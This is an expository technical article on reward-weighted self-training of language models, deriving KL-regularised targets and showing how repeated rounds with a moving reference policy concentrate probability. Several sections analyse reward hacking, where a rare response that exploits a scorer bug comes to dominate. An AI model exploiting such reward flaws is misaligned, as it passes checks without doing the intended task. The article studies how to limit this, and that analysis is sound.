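# Fixed and moving reference policies in reward-weighted self-training

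## Training a model on its own rewarded outputs

Reward-weighted self-training is a way to improve a language model using its own outputs. Developers give the model a set of prompts, score its responses, and then train it further on those responses, giving more weight to the high-scoring ones. They usually repeat this cycle several times. The approach suits mathematics, programming and other work where a computer can easily check an answer, but people who can write thousands of good worked solutions are hard to find and expensive.

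Developers still train models on their own rewarded outputs. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a technical report on a model that interprets images and plans actions in the physical world, describes one cycle. An already trained version of the model wrote four candidate solutions per question, and automatic filters kept about one million of them. The developers then trained a fresh copy of the model on these, mixed with ordinary question-and-answer data. Nathan Lambert, in the chapter *Rejection Sampling* of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), counts the simplest form of the method among the most widely used and least documented in its field, and adds that nobody has a settled explanation of why it works so well.

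Some of the method's behavior follows from fairly simple mathematics, and much of that depends on which version of the model each new round starts from. Two training loops that differ only in this choice, with the same prompts, scoring and fine-tuning code, can produce very different models.

### One round, step by step

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to probabilities it computes, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Self-training needs this variation so that there are different responses to choose between.

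In Lambert's account, developers start each round by choosing prompts. The model writes several responses to each, a scoring model ranks them, and the developers fine-tune the model on the best. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside its neural network, so that it gives a higher probability to a chosen set of texts. Lambert gives a toy example with five prompts and four responses to each, scored between 0 and 1. Keeping the best response to every prompt yields five training examples, with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the five best responses overall includes two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, so the model isn't trained on the prompt it handled worst.

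Discarding a response is the same as giving it a weight of 0, and keeping it is the same as giving it a weight of 1. Softer rules give every response a positive weight, with larger weights for higher scores. In both cases, fine-tuning adjusts the parameters to maximise the sum, over all stored responses, of the weight times the logarithm of the response's probability.

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that, with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the fitted model gives each response a probability proportional to its weight times its probability under the generating model. Suppose the generating model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and the developers weight A by 1 and B by 3. The products are 0.8 and 0.6, which rescale to 57% and 43%. B's probability more than doubles, but A is still more likely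 because it was four times as likely as B to begin with.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning, fine-tuned on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and used the improved model to write the next round. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) applied a similar loop to machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. They fine-tuned several times on each batch of generated translations while raising the minimum score for keeping a translation. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used pass-or-fail scoring on mathematics and programming problems. They called their method ReST-EM, after expectation-maximization, a classical statistical procedure that alternates between reweighting data and refitting a model.

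### Policies and rewards

The theory treats a model as a policy. *Definitions*, the textbook's glossary, describes a policy as a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt, written π(y | x) for response y and prompt x. A policy describes only what the model might write and how often, not how the network computes its answers. The base policy, π0, is the model before any reward-weighted training.

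The reward, r, is the number assigned to a response. It may come from a program that checks the answer, from a reward model (a network trained to predict which responses people prefer), or from another language model acting as judge. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* uses several of these sources. It scores a box drawn around an object by how well it overlaps the correct box, gives a multiple-choice answer 1 or 0, and uses a language-model judge for open-ended questions that no rule can mark. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a model trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-AI used only fixed rules for reasoning problems because it had found that models under heavy training learn to exploit the weaknesses of a learned reward model. Nearly every reward is to some degree a proxy reward, meaning that it only approximates what people want.

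### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Training changes the policy, and the usual measure of how much is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Lambert, in *Regularization*, gives the standard definition for two distributions P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum runs over all possible responses. It comes to zero when the two distributions are identical and is positive otherwise.

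In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible responses, one right and one wrong. The base policy gives each of them a probability of 50%, and a trained policy gives the right one 90%. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the base policy is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, although people in the field often call it one. It also has no upper limit. If P gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under Q, KL(P‖Q) is infinite.

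Developers can use the divergence as a brake, and look for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β · KL(policy‖reference policy)

where the reference policy is the one from which the penalty measures distance. The factor β is the temperature. (Language models have another setting with that name, the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. It is a separate quantity.) In the two-response example, let the right answer earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and let the base policy serve as the reference. Four candidate policies then compare as follows.

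| Probability of the right answer | KL divergence from the base policy | Reward minus penalty, β = 1 | Reward minus penalty, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy answers correctly 73% of the time, because any further improvement would increase the divergence penalty by more than it increased the reward. At β = 0.1, the penalty is so light that the optimal policy is correct almost 100% of the time. A larger β therefore keeps the optimal policy closer to its reference and lowers the reward it obtains.

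### Prior and posterior

Bayesian statistics offers another way to interpret the same trade-off. A prior is a distribution held before seeing some evidence, and a posterior is that distribution after it has been updated on the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the original model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the policy that maximises reward minus penalty as the posterior. Multiplying each response's prior probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior. In the example, the prior odds are even. At β = 1, the reward multiplies the odds of the right answer by e, giving odds of about 2.72 to 1, which is the 73% in the table.

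Korbak and colleagues also explain that without the prior, a model that maximises reward alone should put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or share it among several if they tie. They point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration. The KL penalty prevents it by keeping some of the prior's variety in the target distribution.

Their analysis has one prior, the original model. In a loop with many rounds, the prior in each round is the policy that round reweights, which may or may not be the base policy.

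### The same kind of target by gradient steps

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains the model toward related targets without separate rounds of data collection and fine-tuning. The model writes a small batch of responses, an algorithm computes a small parameter change that would raise reward minus penalty on that batch, and the process repeats thousands of times. According to Singh and colleagues, the main difference is that standard reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the latest policy, whereas a loop like ReST-EM collects a whole dataset from one frozen policy before fitting begins. The frozen-policy loop is easier to run with very large models.

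The methods also differ in how they treat an imperfect fit. Lambert shows that fine-tuning on samples minimises the divergence KL(target‖policy), which is large when the policy gives very little probability to responses that are likely under the target. Penalised reinforcement learning minimises KL(policy‖target), which is large when the policy often produces responses that are rare under the target. Both divergences are zero at an exact match, so for the same target the choice between them matters only when the model cannot match it.

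The correspondence depends on the penalty. In *Lecture 10*, course slides from 2026, Lambert notes that several recent training recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the penalty for moving away from a reference model. Their developers instead limit how far the model can drift from the policy that wrote the current batch. Much confusion about self-training comes from mistaking this policy for the reference.

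### Sampler, reference policy and starting weights

The sampler is the policy that generates a round's training responses. The reference policy is the one that the round reweights, or the one that its KL penalty measures distance from. The starting weights are the network's parameters when fine-tuning begins. The base model often fills all three roles in the first round, so a description of one round may not need to distinguish them, but different models can fill them in later rounds.

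DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and both its sampling policy and its reference policy changed during training. According to DeepSeek-AI, training began from the parameters of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. A frozen "old policy" generated each set of 8,192 responses, which supplied 16 successive updates, so at the last update the model was 15 updates ahead of its sampler. The KL penalty measured distance from a separate reference model, which the developers replaced with the latest policy every 400 steps. The 10,400-step run therefore used 26 reference models in succession.

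In the *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* cycle, a model that had just finished reinforcement learning wrote the solutions, and the developers used them to fine-tune a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) from before that training. The developers reasoned that fine-tuning the reinforcement-learned model instead would have carried over the narrow range of responses it had developed.

Restarting each round from the original checkpoint does not necessarily keep the base policy as the prior. Shu and colleagues show that a perfect fit depends on the sampler and the weights given to responses, not on the starting parameters. The starting parameters matter in practice because fine-tuning is brief and imperfect, so traces of the old model remain. But if the latest policy generates the responses, training moves the fresh copy towards a reweighted version of that policy, whatever the starting parameters.

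A loop can sample from its latest policy and still train toward a target defined by the base policy if it corrects for the difference between the two. Shu and colleagues show that each response's weight must then be multiplied by the response's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the sampler. In the two-response example, suppose the sampler already gives the right answer 73% of the time, while the reference is still the base policy at 50%. At β = 1, this ratio exactly cancels the advantage that the reward gives to the right answer, so both responses get equal weight. Equal weights are correct here because the samples already have the target's proportions. Without the ratio, the loop would apply the reward again to a policy that already reflects it.

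Suppose one round at β = 1 has raised the probability of the right answer from 50% to 73%, and the developers begin a second round with the same prompts and checker. The target stays at 73% if this round reweights the base policy, but rises to 88% if it reweights the policy just trained. The choice also affects what the model will be like after ten rounds.

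## The one-shot target: the base policy times exp(reward/β)

The first round normally starts from the base policy, whichever policy the second round reweights. The one-shot target is the best possible result of that first round for a given reward r and β. It is the Bayesian posterior described above, which is the base policy times exp(r/β), rescaled.

Suppose a prompt has three types of response. Type A is an ordinary failed attempt, and type B is a sound solution. The base model writes type C once in 10,000 attempts, and the scorer gives it the highest score. C might be an unusually elegant solution or nonsense that exploits a bug in the scorer, but the calculation is the same in both cases.

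| Response type | Base probability | Reward | exp(r/β) at β = 1 | Product | One-shot target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.768 |
| B | 0.0999 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.2716 | 0.232 |
| C | 0.0001 | 1.5 | 4.482 | 0.00045 | 0.00038 |

The products sum to 1.172, and dividing each product by that sum gives the last column. At β = 1, the change is fairly mild. The average reward rises from 0.10 to 0.23, but the model still fails 77% of the time. C becomes almost four times as likely but still appears only about once in 2,600 attempts.

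### Why this policy is the optimum

Written out in full for a single prompt, reward minus penalty is

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π0(y) )

Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the two sums become one:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Call its sum Z. This is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's responses, and in the example it is 1.172. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution:

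π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Replacing the square brackets with Z·π*(y) and separating out the Z leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term depends only on the base policy, the reward and β, so training can't change it. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence in the second term is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum, with a value of β · log Z. In the example this is 0.159, compared with 0.100 for the unchanged base policy.

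The result is older than language-model training. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves a version for whole sequences of states, such as those an agent passes through during a task, and traces it to "control as inference", a line of work that treats choosing actions as a problem in statistics. Shu and colleagues prove it for very general sets of responses, if the reward has a finite range. They also point out that the target cannot include a response that the base policy can never produce, whatever its reward, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

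The last equation also gives the cost of missing the target. A policy π falls short of the optimum by exactly β · KL(π‖π*).

### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues give a Bayesian reading in which exp(r/β) acts as a likelihood, the probability of some evidence given the response. A probability can't exceed 1, so this reading needs rewards of zero or less. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward ensures this without changing the target, because the resulting constant factor cancels in the division by Z.

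In the example, the shifted rewards are −1.5, −0.5 and 0, and their exponentials are 0.22, 0.61 and 1. Suppose a judge approves 22% of A responses, 61% of B responses and every C response. Sampling from the base model and keeping only the approved responses would then give A, B and C in the proportions of the one-shot target. This would discard about 74% of the samples. Korbak and colleagues point out more generally that filtering a model's outputs and training it with a KL penalty can both approximate the same posterior.

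A trained model may be disappointing because the target was badly chosen or because the model doesn't match it. Longer training helps only with the second problem.

Besides arguing that the optimum of maximising reward alone is a single top-scoring response, they cite experiments in translation, summarisation, story writing, dialogue and code generation in which models trained this way became less fluent and more repetitive. They also point out that reinforcement learning without a penalty degenerates, whereas Generative Distributional Control, which fits a model to a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of penalised reinforcement learning. They conclude that penalised training succeeds because it matches a distribution, and that the reward maximisation is incidental.

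Some alignment researchers dispute the premise that collapse is bad in itself. If someone asks for the shortest path through a maze and the reward correctly identifies it, the model should give that path every time. If someone wants ten different drafts, the reward can favor drafts that differ from earlier ones. These researchers find it odd to seek variety by keeping a model close to its original training text. On this view, the KL penalty is useful because it keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing too fast for the reward model to keep up, but there is no special reason to treat the base policy as a standard.

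One objection to maximising the reward alone is that it assumes the reward is good enough for that. A base policy trained on a great deal of human writing contains information about sensible answers that a reward model may lack, and a Bayesian would not discard a prior because of one unreliable piece of evidence. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far to trust the reward. The rest is about what the model is for, because a policy that takes actions needs a prior less than a model meant to predict what people would write.

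*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of the safety of predictive models, accepts the Bayesian result as a reason to use KL penalties. With a weak penalty, the model updates as though the reward were "absolute truth", and with a strong one it updates only modestly. But the paper cautions that in practice explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL distance. It cites a finding that penalties gain more proxy reward at the same distance but no more true reward. That finding weakens the practical case for the penalty but doesn't affect the derivation, which is about the optimum of the objective and not about true reward.

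Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why, in experiments, average reward grows during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The formula for the target produces this pattern when β is large. The gain in average reward is then close to V/β, where V is the variance of the reward under the base policy, and the divergence is close to V/(2β²), so the gain is approximately √(2V · KL). However, this relation holds across the targets for different values of β, and a model partway through training need not match any of them.

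### Reaching the target with weighted fine-tuning

A developer who wants the one-shot target doesn't need reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on stored responses can reach it too, if the weights are right.

Let q(y) be the probability that the sampler produces response y, and w(y) the weight that the developer gives it. With unlimited samples, fine-tuning minimises

L(π) = −Σ q(y) · w(y) · log π(y)

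Let w̄ be the average weight, Σ q(y)·w(y). Then the products q(y)·w(y)/w̄ sum to 1 and form a distribution, which can be called π̃. Substituting it into the loss gives

L(π) = w̄ · KL(π̃‖π) + a constant

where the constant does not depend on the model being trained. The loss is lowest when π equals π̃, which is why a perfect fit gives the sampler times the weight, rescaled.

The product q·w must be proportional to π0·exp(r/β) for π̃ to equal the one-shot target. If the base policy generates the samples, q is π0 and the weight is exp(r/β)/Z. For any other sampler, this weight must be multiplied by the correction described earlier, here π0(y)/q(y), and the sampler must be able to produce every response that has nonzero probability under the target. Shu and colleagues prove that these weights are unique up to a constant factor for each prompt.

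That constant factor doesn't change the target for any one prompt, but it determines how much each prompt counts in training. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, β is 0.1, and the base model passes one prompt 90% of the time and another 1% of the time. If the developers weight samples by exp(r/β) without dividing by Z, the average weight is about 19,800 on the easy prompt and 221 on the hard one, so the easy prompt counts about 90 times as much. A model that could fit both prompts perfectly would learn the same policy with or without the division, but a real model's training is likely to go mostly toward the problem it could already solve.

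Leaving out the factor π0/q causes a larger error. Suppose the developers add hints to the prompt when sampling, so that A, B and C each make up a third of the responses, and then train the model to answer without the hints. With weights of exp(r/β) at β = 1 and no π0/q correction, the fitted policy gives A 12%, B 33% and C 55%, while the correct share for C is 0.04%. The hints were meant to help the developers find good responses, but without the correction they also change the policy the model learns. The developers may want that policy, but it is not the one-shot target.

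Using the reward itself as the weight also changes the policy. Shu and colleagues show this with the two-response example, in which the right answer earns 1 and the wrong one 0. The wrong answer then has zero weight, so a perfectly fitted model gives the right one 100% of the time, compared with 73% for the target at β = 1. By the identity above, this overshoot lowers the objective by β · log(1/0.73), or 0.31, and more data won't reduce that loss. At β = 0.1 the loss is less than 0.00001, because the target itself almost always gives the right answer.

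Another problem with raw rewards is that the result depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1 to both scores in the example gives weights of 2 and 1, so the fitted model chooses the better response 67% of the time, which is now below the target. With exponential weights, the added constant cancels, and the model chooses the better response 73% of the time with or without it.

Exponential weighting also keeps low-scoring responses in the training data. In the A, B, C example, A responses have 77% of the total weight even though their reward is zero. They maintain the model's existing behavior. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyzes a similar effect in a simplified model whose outputs come from an old cluster and a new one. It proves that fine-tuning only on examples from the new cluster drives the probability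 of the old one to zero, even if the model begins with a perfect description of both. If a fraction of the training examples come from the old cluster, that cluster keeps the same fraction of the model's probability.

### What one round preserves

Dividing the target probability of one response by that of another makes Z cancel. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the result in logarithms:

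log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π0(y₁) / π0(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

The base policy supplies the first term and the reward supplies the second. Several properties of the one-shot target follow almost immediately.

If two responses earn the same reward, the second term is zero and their relative odds don't change. Suppose type B includes algebraic and geometric solutions, and the base model writes fifteen algebraic ones for every geometric one. Both kinds become more common in the target at the expense of type A, but the ratio between them is still fifteen to one, whatever the value of β.

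Multiplying by exp(r/β), which is positive for any finite reward, keeps every positive base probability above zero and leaves every zero at zero. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find the same limits in a recent training method whose target is a frozen reference policy multiplied by an exponential of the reward. Such a target can preserve or reweight the kinds of output already in the reference, but it can't add new ones.

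There is also a limit on how far any probability can move. The density ratio, π*(y)/π0(y), equals exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Because Z is an average of exp(r/β), it lies between the smallest and largest values of that quantity. The density ratio therefore can't exceed

exp( (highest reward − lowest reward) / β )

and it can't fall below 1 divided by the same number. In the example the rewards span 1.5, so at β = 1 no response can become more than 4.48 times as likely as it was, or less than 0.22 times as likely. The actual ratios are 0.85 for A, 2.32 for B and 3.82 for C. The same limit applies to any collection of responses, such as all those that exploit a certain bug, and so it restricts how much a flawed reward can promote rare bad behavior in one round.

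A policy can give every response a positive probability and still collapse, in practice, onto one response or a few. A developer who draws a thousand samples will almost certainly never see a response whose probability is one in a billion. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator with the same kind of KL-penalised objective and correctly states that the probabilities are positive, but its conclusion that the generator therefore cannot collapse doesn't follow in any practical sense.

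### A small β concentrates the target in one step

The reward and β enter the formula only through their ratio r/β, so dividing β by ten has the same effect as multiplying every reward by ten. For the running example, reweighting the base policy once gives the following targets.

| β | A | B | C | Upper limit on the density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.232 | 0.00038 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.00036 | 0.870 | 0.129 | 3.3 million |
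| 0.05 | 0.0000000008 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 11 trillion |

At β = 0.1, the failed attempts have almost vanished and C makes up 13% of responses. At β = 0.05, C makes up nearly all of them. The upper limit still holds in both cases, but it is no longer informative. C started with a probability of 0.0001, so it could never become more than 10,000 times as likely, and the limit exceeds 10,000 once β drops below about 0.16.

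GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this is normal in practice. They calculate that, when two responses are equally likely under the base policy, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better one 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other at β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. A model that loses its variety under these settings may have reached its target, in which case a better optimiser would not help.

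They also calculate that a rare response overtakes a common one with a lower reward when β falls below the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their base log probabilities. In a small simulation with two clusters of good answers, they predicted that the preference would switch at β ≈ 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. For B and C, the reward difference is 0.5 and the difference in log probability is 6.9, so C overtakes B at β ≈ 0.072. A developer who lowers β from 1 to that value mostly exchanges A responses for B responses, and lowering it further exchanges B responses for C responses.

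A checker that gives 1 to every correct answer leaves the odds between correct answers at their base values, however low β is. An unusual but correct method therefore never becomes more likely relative to the usual one. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a second way that the objective itself limits variety, although the same property prevents a single round from eliminating the less common method.

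They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format and 0 for anything else. With the standard method, the model learned the format, but in all but one run, across several values of β, it ended up producing only one of the numbers. In most runs this was 1, which the base model already favored. The formula explains the preference for 1 but not the complete disappearance of 2, unless the base model almost never wrote 2, because equal rewards should have kept the original odds. Any run that settled on 2 contradicted the formula. The model therefore lost more variety than the target calls for, and the training process must account for the additional loss.

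GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, changes the reward. It chooses an anchor, the response with the highest base probability among those that score above a threshold. Every other response above the threshold receives the anchor's reward plus β times the anchor's log base probability minus its own. This offsets the differences in base probability, so all the responses above the threshold become equally likely in the target. In the running example, with a threshold of 1 and β = 1, B is the anchor and C's reward rises from 1.5 to 7.9. The new target gives A 62% and B and C 19% each.

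In the test with the two numbers, many runs with the altered reward produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On open-ended questions, the two versions of the method averaged 1.45 and 1.60 on a second reward model not used in training, while two standard algorithms averaged 1.28 and 1.32. The standard errors were about 0.1, so only the higher-scoring version is clearly ahead. Most measures of variety improved, but the one based on differences in meaning did not.

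*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reward-maximising part of the objective, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome. Without a KL penalty, this leads to a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the example, that policy would never produce A, and would produce B 40% of the time and C 60% of the time.

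Under both remedies, a low base probability no longer holds a response back. This is useful if C is an elegant solution that the base model seldom finds. But if C is an exploit, its low base probability was the main thing keeping it out of the model's answers. At β = 1, one round with the first remedy's altered reward makes C about 1,900 times as likely, compared with less than four times as likely with the original reward.

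## What repeated reweighting converges to

In moving-prior iteration, each round's result becomes the next round's reference policy. The first round, already described, ends at best at the one-shot target. Each later round multiplies the previous round's result by exp(r/β) again, with the same prompts, reward and β.

Let πₖ be the policy after k rounds. If every round reaches its target exactly, then

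πₖ₊₁(y) ∝ πₖ(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", so that the right-hand side needs rescaling to sum to 1. It follows that

πₖ(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(k·r(y)/β)

The proof is by induction. For k = 0 the exponential equals 1, and the formula gives the base policy. Now suppose the formula holds after k rounds. One more round multiplies each probability by exp(r(y)/β), and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

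πₖ₊₁(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(k·r(y)/β) · exp(r(y)/β) = π0(y) · exp((k+1)·r(y)/β)

Each round's rescaling divides every response's probability by the same number, so it doesn't change the proportions. The formula therefore holds after k+1 rounds and, by induction, for every k.

Replacing β with β/k in the one-shot formula gives the same expression, so k exact rounds produce the KL-regularised optimum relative to the starting policy at an effective temperature of β/k. Shu and colleagues prove this for weighted fine-tuning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for reinforcement learning with reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the latest policy. Its summarisation experiment compared a run with resets at β = 0.3 to a fixed-reference run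 at β = 0.06. The two runs had roughly equal proxy rewards at about the point where the formula predicts a match, but their true rewards differed.

The proof requires the exponents to add, but not to be equal. If β changes between rounds, the reward is multiplied by the sum of 1/β over all rounds. If the developers retrain their reward model halfway through, the exponent is the sum of the old and new models' contributions. The old model's mistakes therefore stay in the policy unless the new rewards are large enough to outweigh them.

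### One curve of policies

Both procedures produce members of a single family of distributions:

πₐ(y) = π0(y) · exp(a·r(y)) / Z(a)

Here a is the accumulated tilt, the total factor multiplying the reward relative to the base policy, and Z(a) is the average of exp(a·r) over the base policy's responses. The effective temperature is 1/a. At a = 0 the policy is the base policy. As a increases, it moves along a curve, shifting probability toward the highest-scoring responses.

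Reweighting the base policy once sets a target of a = 1/β. If later rounds also reweight the base policy, the target stays the same, and more rounds can only bring the model closer to it. In moving-prior iteration, each round adds another 1/β to a, so a = k/β after k rounds. Running ten rounds instead of five therefore halves the effective temperature.

Running whole rounds reaches only some points on the curve. With β = 1, the available effective temperatures are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and so on. Shu and colleagues calculate that stopping at the round nearest to a desired temperature gives an error of at most the range of the rewards divided by 2β in the logarithm of any response's probability. A larger β brings the available points closer together but requires more rounds to move the same distance along the curve.

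In the earlier example, A is a failed attempt with reward 0, B is a sound solution with reward 1, and C is a very rare response with reward 1.5. With β = 1, exact rounds move the policy as follows.

| Round | Effective temperature | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.900 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.768 | 0.232 | 0.0004 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
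| 2 | 0.5 | 0.549 | 0.450 | 0.0012 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.057 | 0.932 | 0.011 | 0.95 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.870 | 0.129 | 1.06 | 2.81 |
| 14 | 0.071 | 0.000004 | 0.477 | 0.523 | 1.26 | 5.23 |
| 20 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 1.48 | 8.73 |

Rounds 10 and 20 match the one-shot targets given earlier for β = 0.1 and β = 0.05, respectively. With the same settings throughout, the model gives a sound solution 93% of the time after five rounds, but after 20 rounds it gives C 96% of the time.

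Each round multiplies the odds of C against B by exp(0.5), about 1.65, because C's reward is 0.5 higher. The base model produces B 999 times as often as C, so C overtakes B after 2·ln 999 rounds, about 13.8. If C had been a thousand times rarer in the base model, overtaking B would have taken only another 13.8 rounds.

The limit on how far any probability can move compounds in the same way. In one round at β = 1, no response in the example can become more than 4.48 times as likely. After ten rounds the limit is 4.48 to the tenth power, or about 3.3 million, although no single round exceeds the original limit relative to its own reference.

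### The same evidence counted k times

In Bayesian terms, the first round updates the prior on the evidence from the reward. The second round uses the posterior as its prior and updates it on the same evidence again, like a doctor who becomes more certain of a diagnosis each time they reread the same test result.

In the previous section, the judge's approvals gave the one-shot target. To get the tenth-round policy the same way, the judge would have to approve a response ten separate times, with the original chances of 22% for A, 61% for B and 100% for C each time. Only about one base-model response in 1,300 would pass all ten. Of those, 87% would be B and 13% would be C.

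Ten approvals would justify that much confidence if they came from ten judges who made independent errors. In a loop with an unchanging scorer, all ten come from the same score. If a bug inflates C's score, it does so by the same amount in every round, and the error accumulates with the rest of the reward.

This is a mistake only if β was meant to express how much the developers trust the reward. Someone who wants an effective temperature of 0.1 can choose β = 1 and plan for ten rounds, which gives the same result as one reweighting at 0.1. The risk is that developers choose β as though it applied to the whole run, then set the number of rounds for other reasons.

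### How fast reward and divergence grow

The curve also determines how quickly a policy gains reward and how quickly it moves away from the base model. Let R(a) be the average reward under πₐ, and let V(a) be the variance of the reward, which is the average squared distance of a response's reward from R(a).

Taking the logarithm of the formula for πₐ gives

log πₐ(y) = log π0(y) + a·r(y) − log Z(a)

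The derivative of log Z(a) with respect to a is R(a), because differentiating exp(a·r) brings down a factor of r, and dividing by Z(a) turns the sum into an average under πₐ. Therefore

d/da log πₐ(y) = r(y) − R(a)

A response's probability rises while its reward is above the current average and falls once the average exceeds that reward. In the example, B's probability peaks at about 96% between rounds 6 and 7, when the average reward reaches 1. After that, B's probability falls because its reward is below average, even though B is a sound solution and its reward hasn't changed.

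The growth of the average reward follows from the same equation. Each response's probability changes at the rate πₐ(y)·(r(y) − R(a)). Multiplying by r(y) and summing over responses gives the average of r² minus the square of the average of r, which is the variance:

dR/da = V(a)

Shu and colleagues derive this identity too. Since a variance is never negative, exact rounds never lower the average reward. They raise it fastest when the model's responses differ most in score. With a pass-or-fail reward and a pass rate of p, the variance is p(1 − p). The pass rate on a prompt therefore rises about 25 times as fast when it is 50% as when it is 1%, and it doesn't change when it is 0% or 100%.

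For the divergence, the logarithm of πₐ(y)/π0(y) is a·r(y) − log Z(a). Averaging this over the responses of πₐ gives

KL(πₐ‖π0) = a·R(a) − log Z(a)

The derivative of the first term is R(a) + a·V(a), and the derivative of the second is R(a). The difference is a·V(a). Because the divergence is zero at a = 0, it must equal the accumulated total:

KL(πₐ‖π0) = ∫₀ᵃ s·V(s) ds

Because of the factor s, a step of a given size adds more divergence later in training than at the start, if the variance is the same. Early on, the variance is close to its base value V(0), so the integral is approximately V(0)·a²/2. Since a is k/β, k rounds produce about k² times the divergence of a single round, but only about k times the increase in average reward.

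The divergence grows only approximately with the square of the number of rounds. With β = 10 in the A, B, C example, it is 0.00048 after one round and 0.074 after ten. That is about 155 times as much, rather than 100 times, because the variance doubles over those rounds. Much later the divergence must level off, because it can't exceed log(1/p), where p is the base probability of giving one of the highest-scoring responses. In the example, this limit is log 10,000, or 9.21.

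This growth is easy to miss if developers measure each round's divergence only from that round's reference. At β = 1, the policy diverges from its reference by 0.07, 0.12, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04 in the first five rounds. These divergences add up to just over 0.4, but the fifth policy's divergence from the base policy is 1.98. KL divergences don't add up like distances, so a series of small steps in a consistent direction can produce a total divergence much larger than their sum.

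The average reward can also mislead. It rises from 0.23 to 0.45 in the second round, but only from 0.99 to 1.04 over the three rounds from the sixth to the ninth, when the per-round divergence is below 0.01. Nearly all the responses are type B by then, so the variance is low and the averages barely move. A developer watching both numbers might reasonably but wrongly conclude that training had converged. C's odds against B still grow by 65% a round, and the average reward rises faster again once C is common enough to affect it.

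### Origins of the update

The multiplicative weights method, which comes from the theory of repeated decisions and predates language models, gives each option a weight and raises or lowers it after every round according to the option's latest payoff. The exponential version multiplies the weight by an exponential of that payoff, so the weight depends on the option's total payoff so far. Payoffs usually change from round to round, so each round adds new information to the total. Moving-prior iteration with an unchanging reward is the special case in which the total after k rounds is k·r.

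Peters, Mulling and Altun (2010) applied a related idea to reinforcement learning in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*. Relative entropy is another name for KL divergence. They argued that improving a policy often destroys information, which leads to premature convergence and implausible solutions. They therefore limited the information lost in each update, and the resulting method has an exact update step. Shu and colleagues describe each exact round of moving-prior iteration as the standard relative-entropy step for improving a policy. But limiting the loss in each update does not by itself keep the total loss small, as the sums above show.

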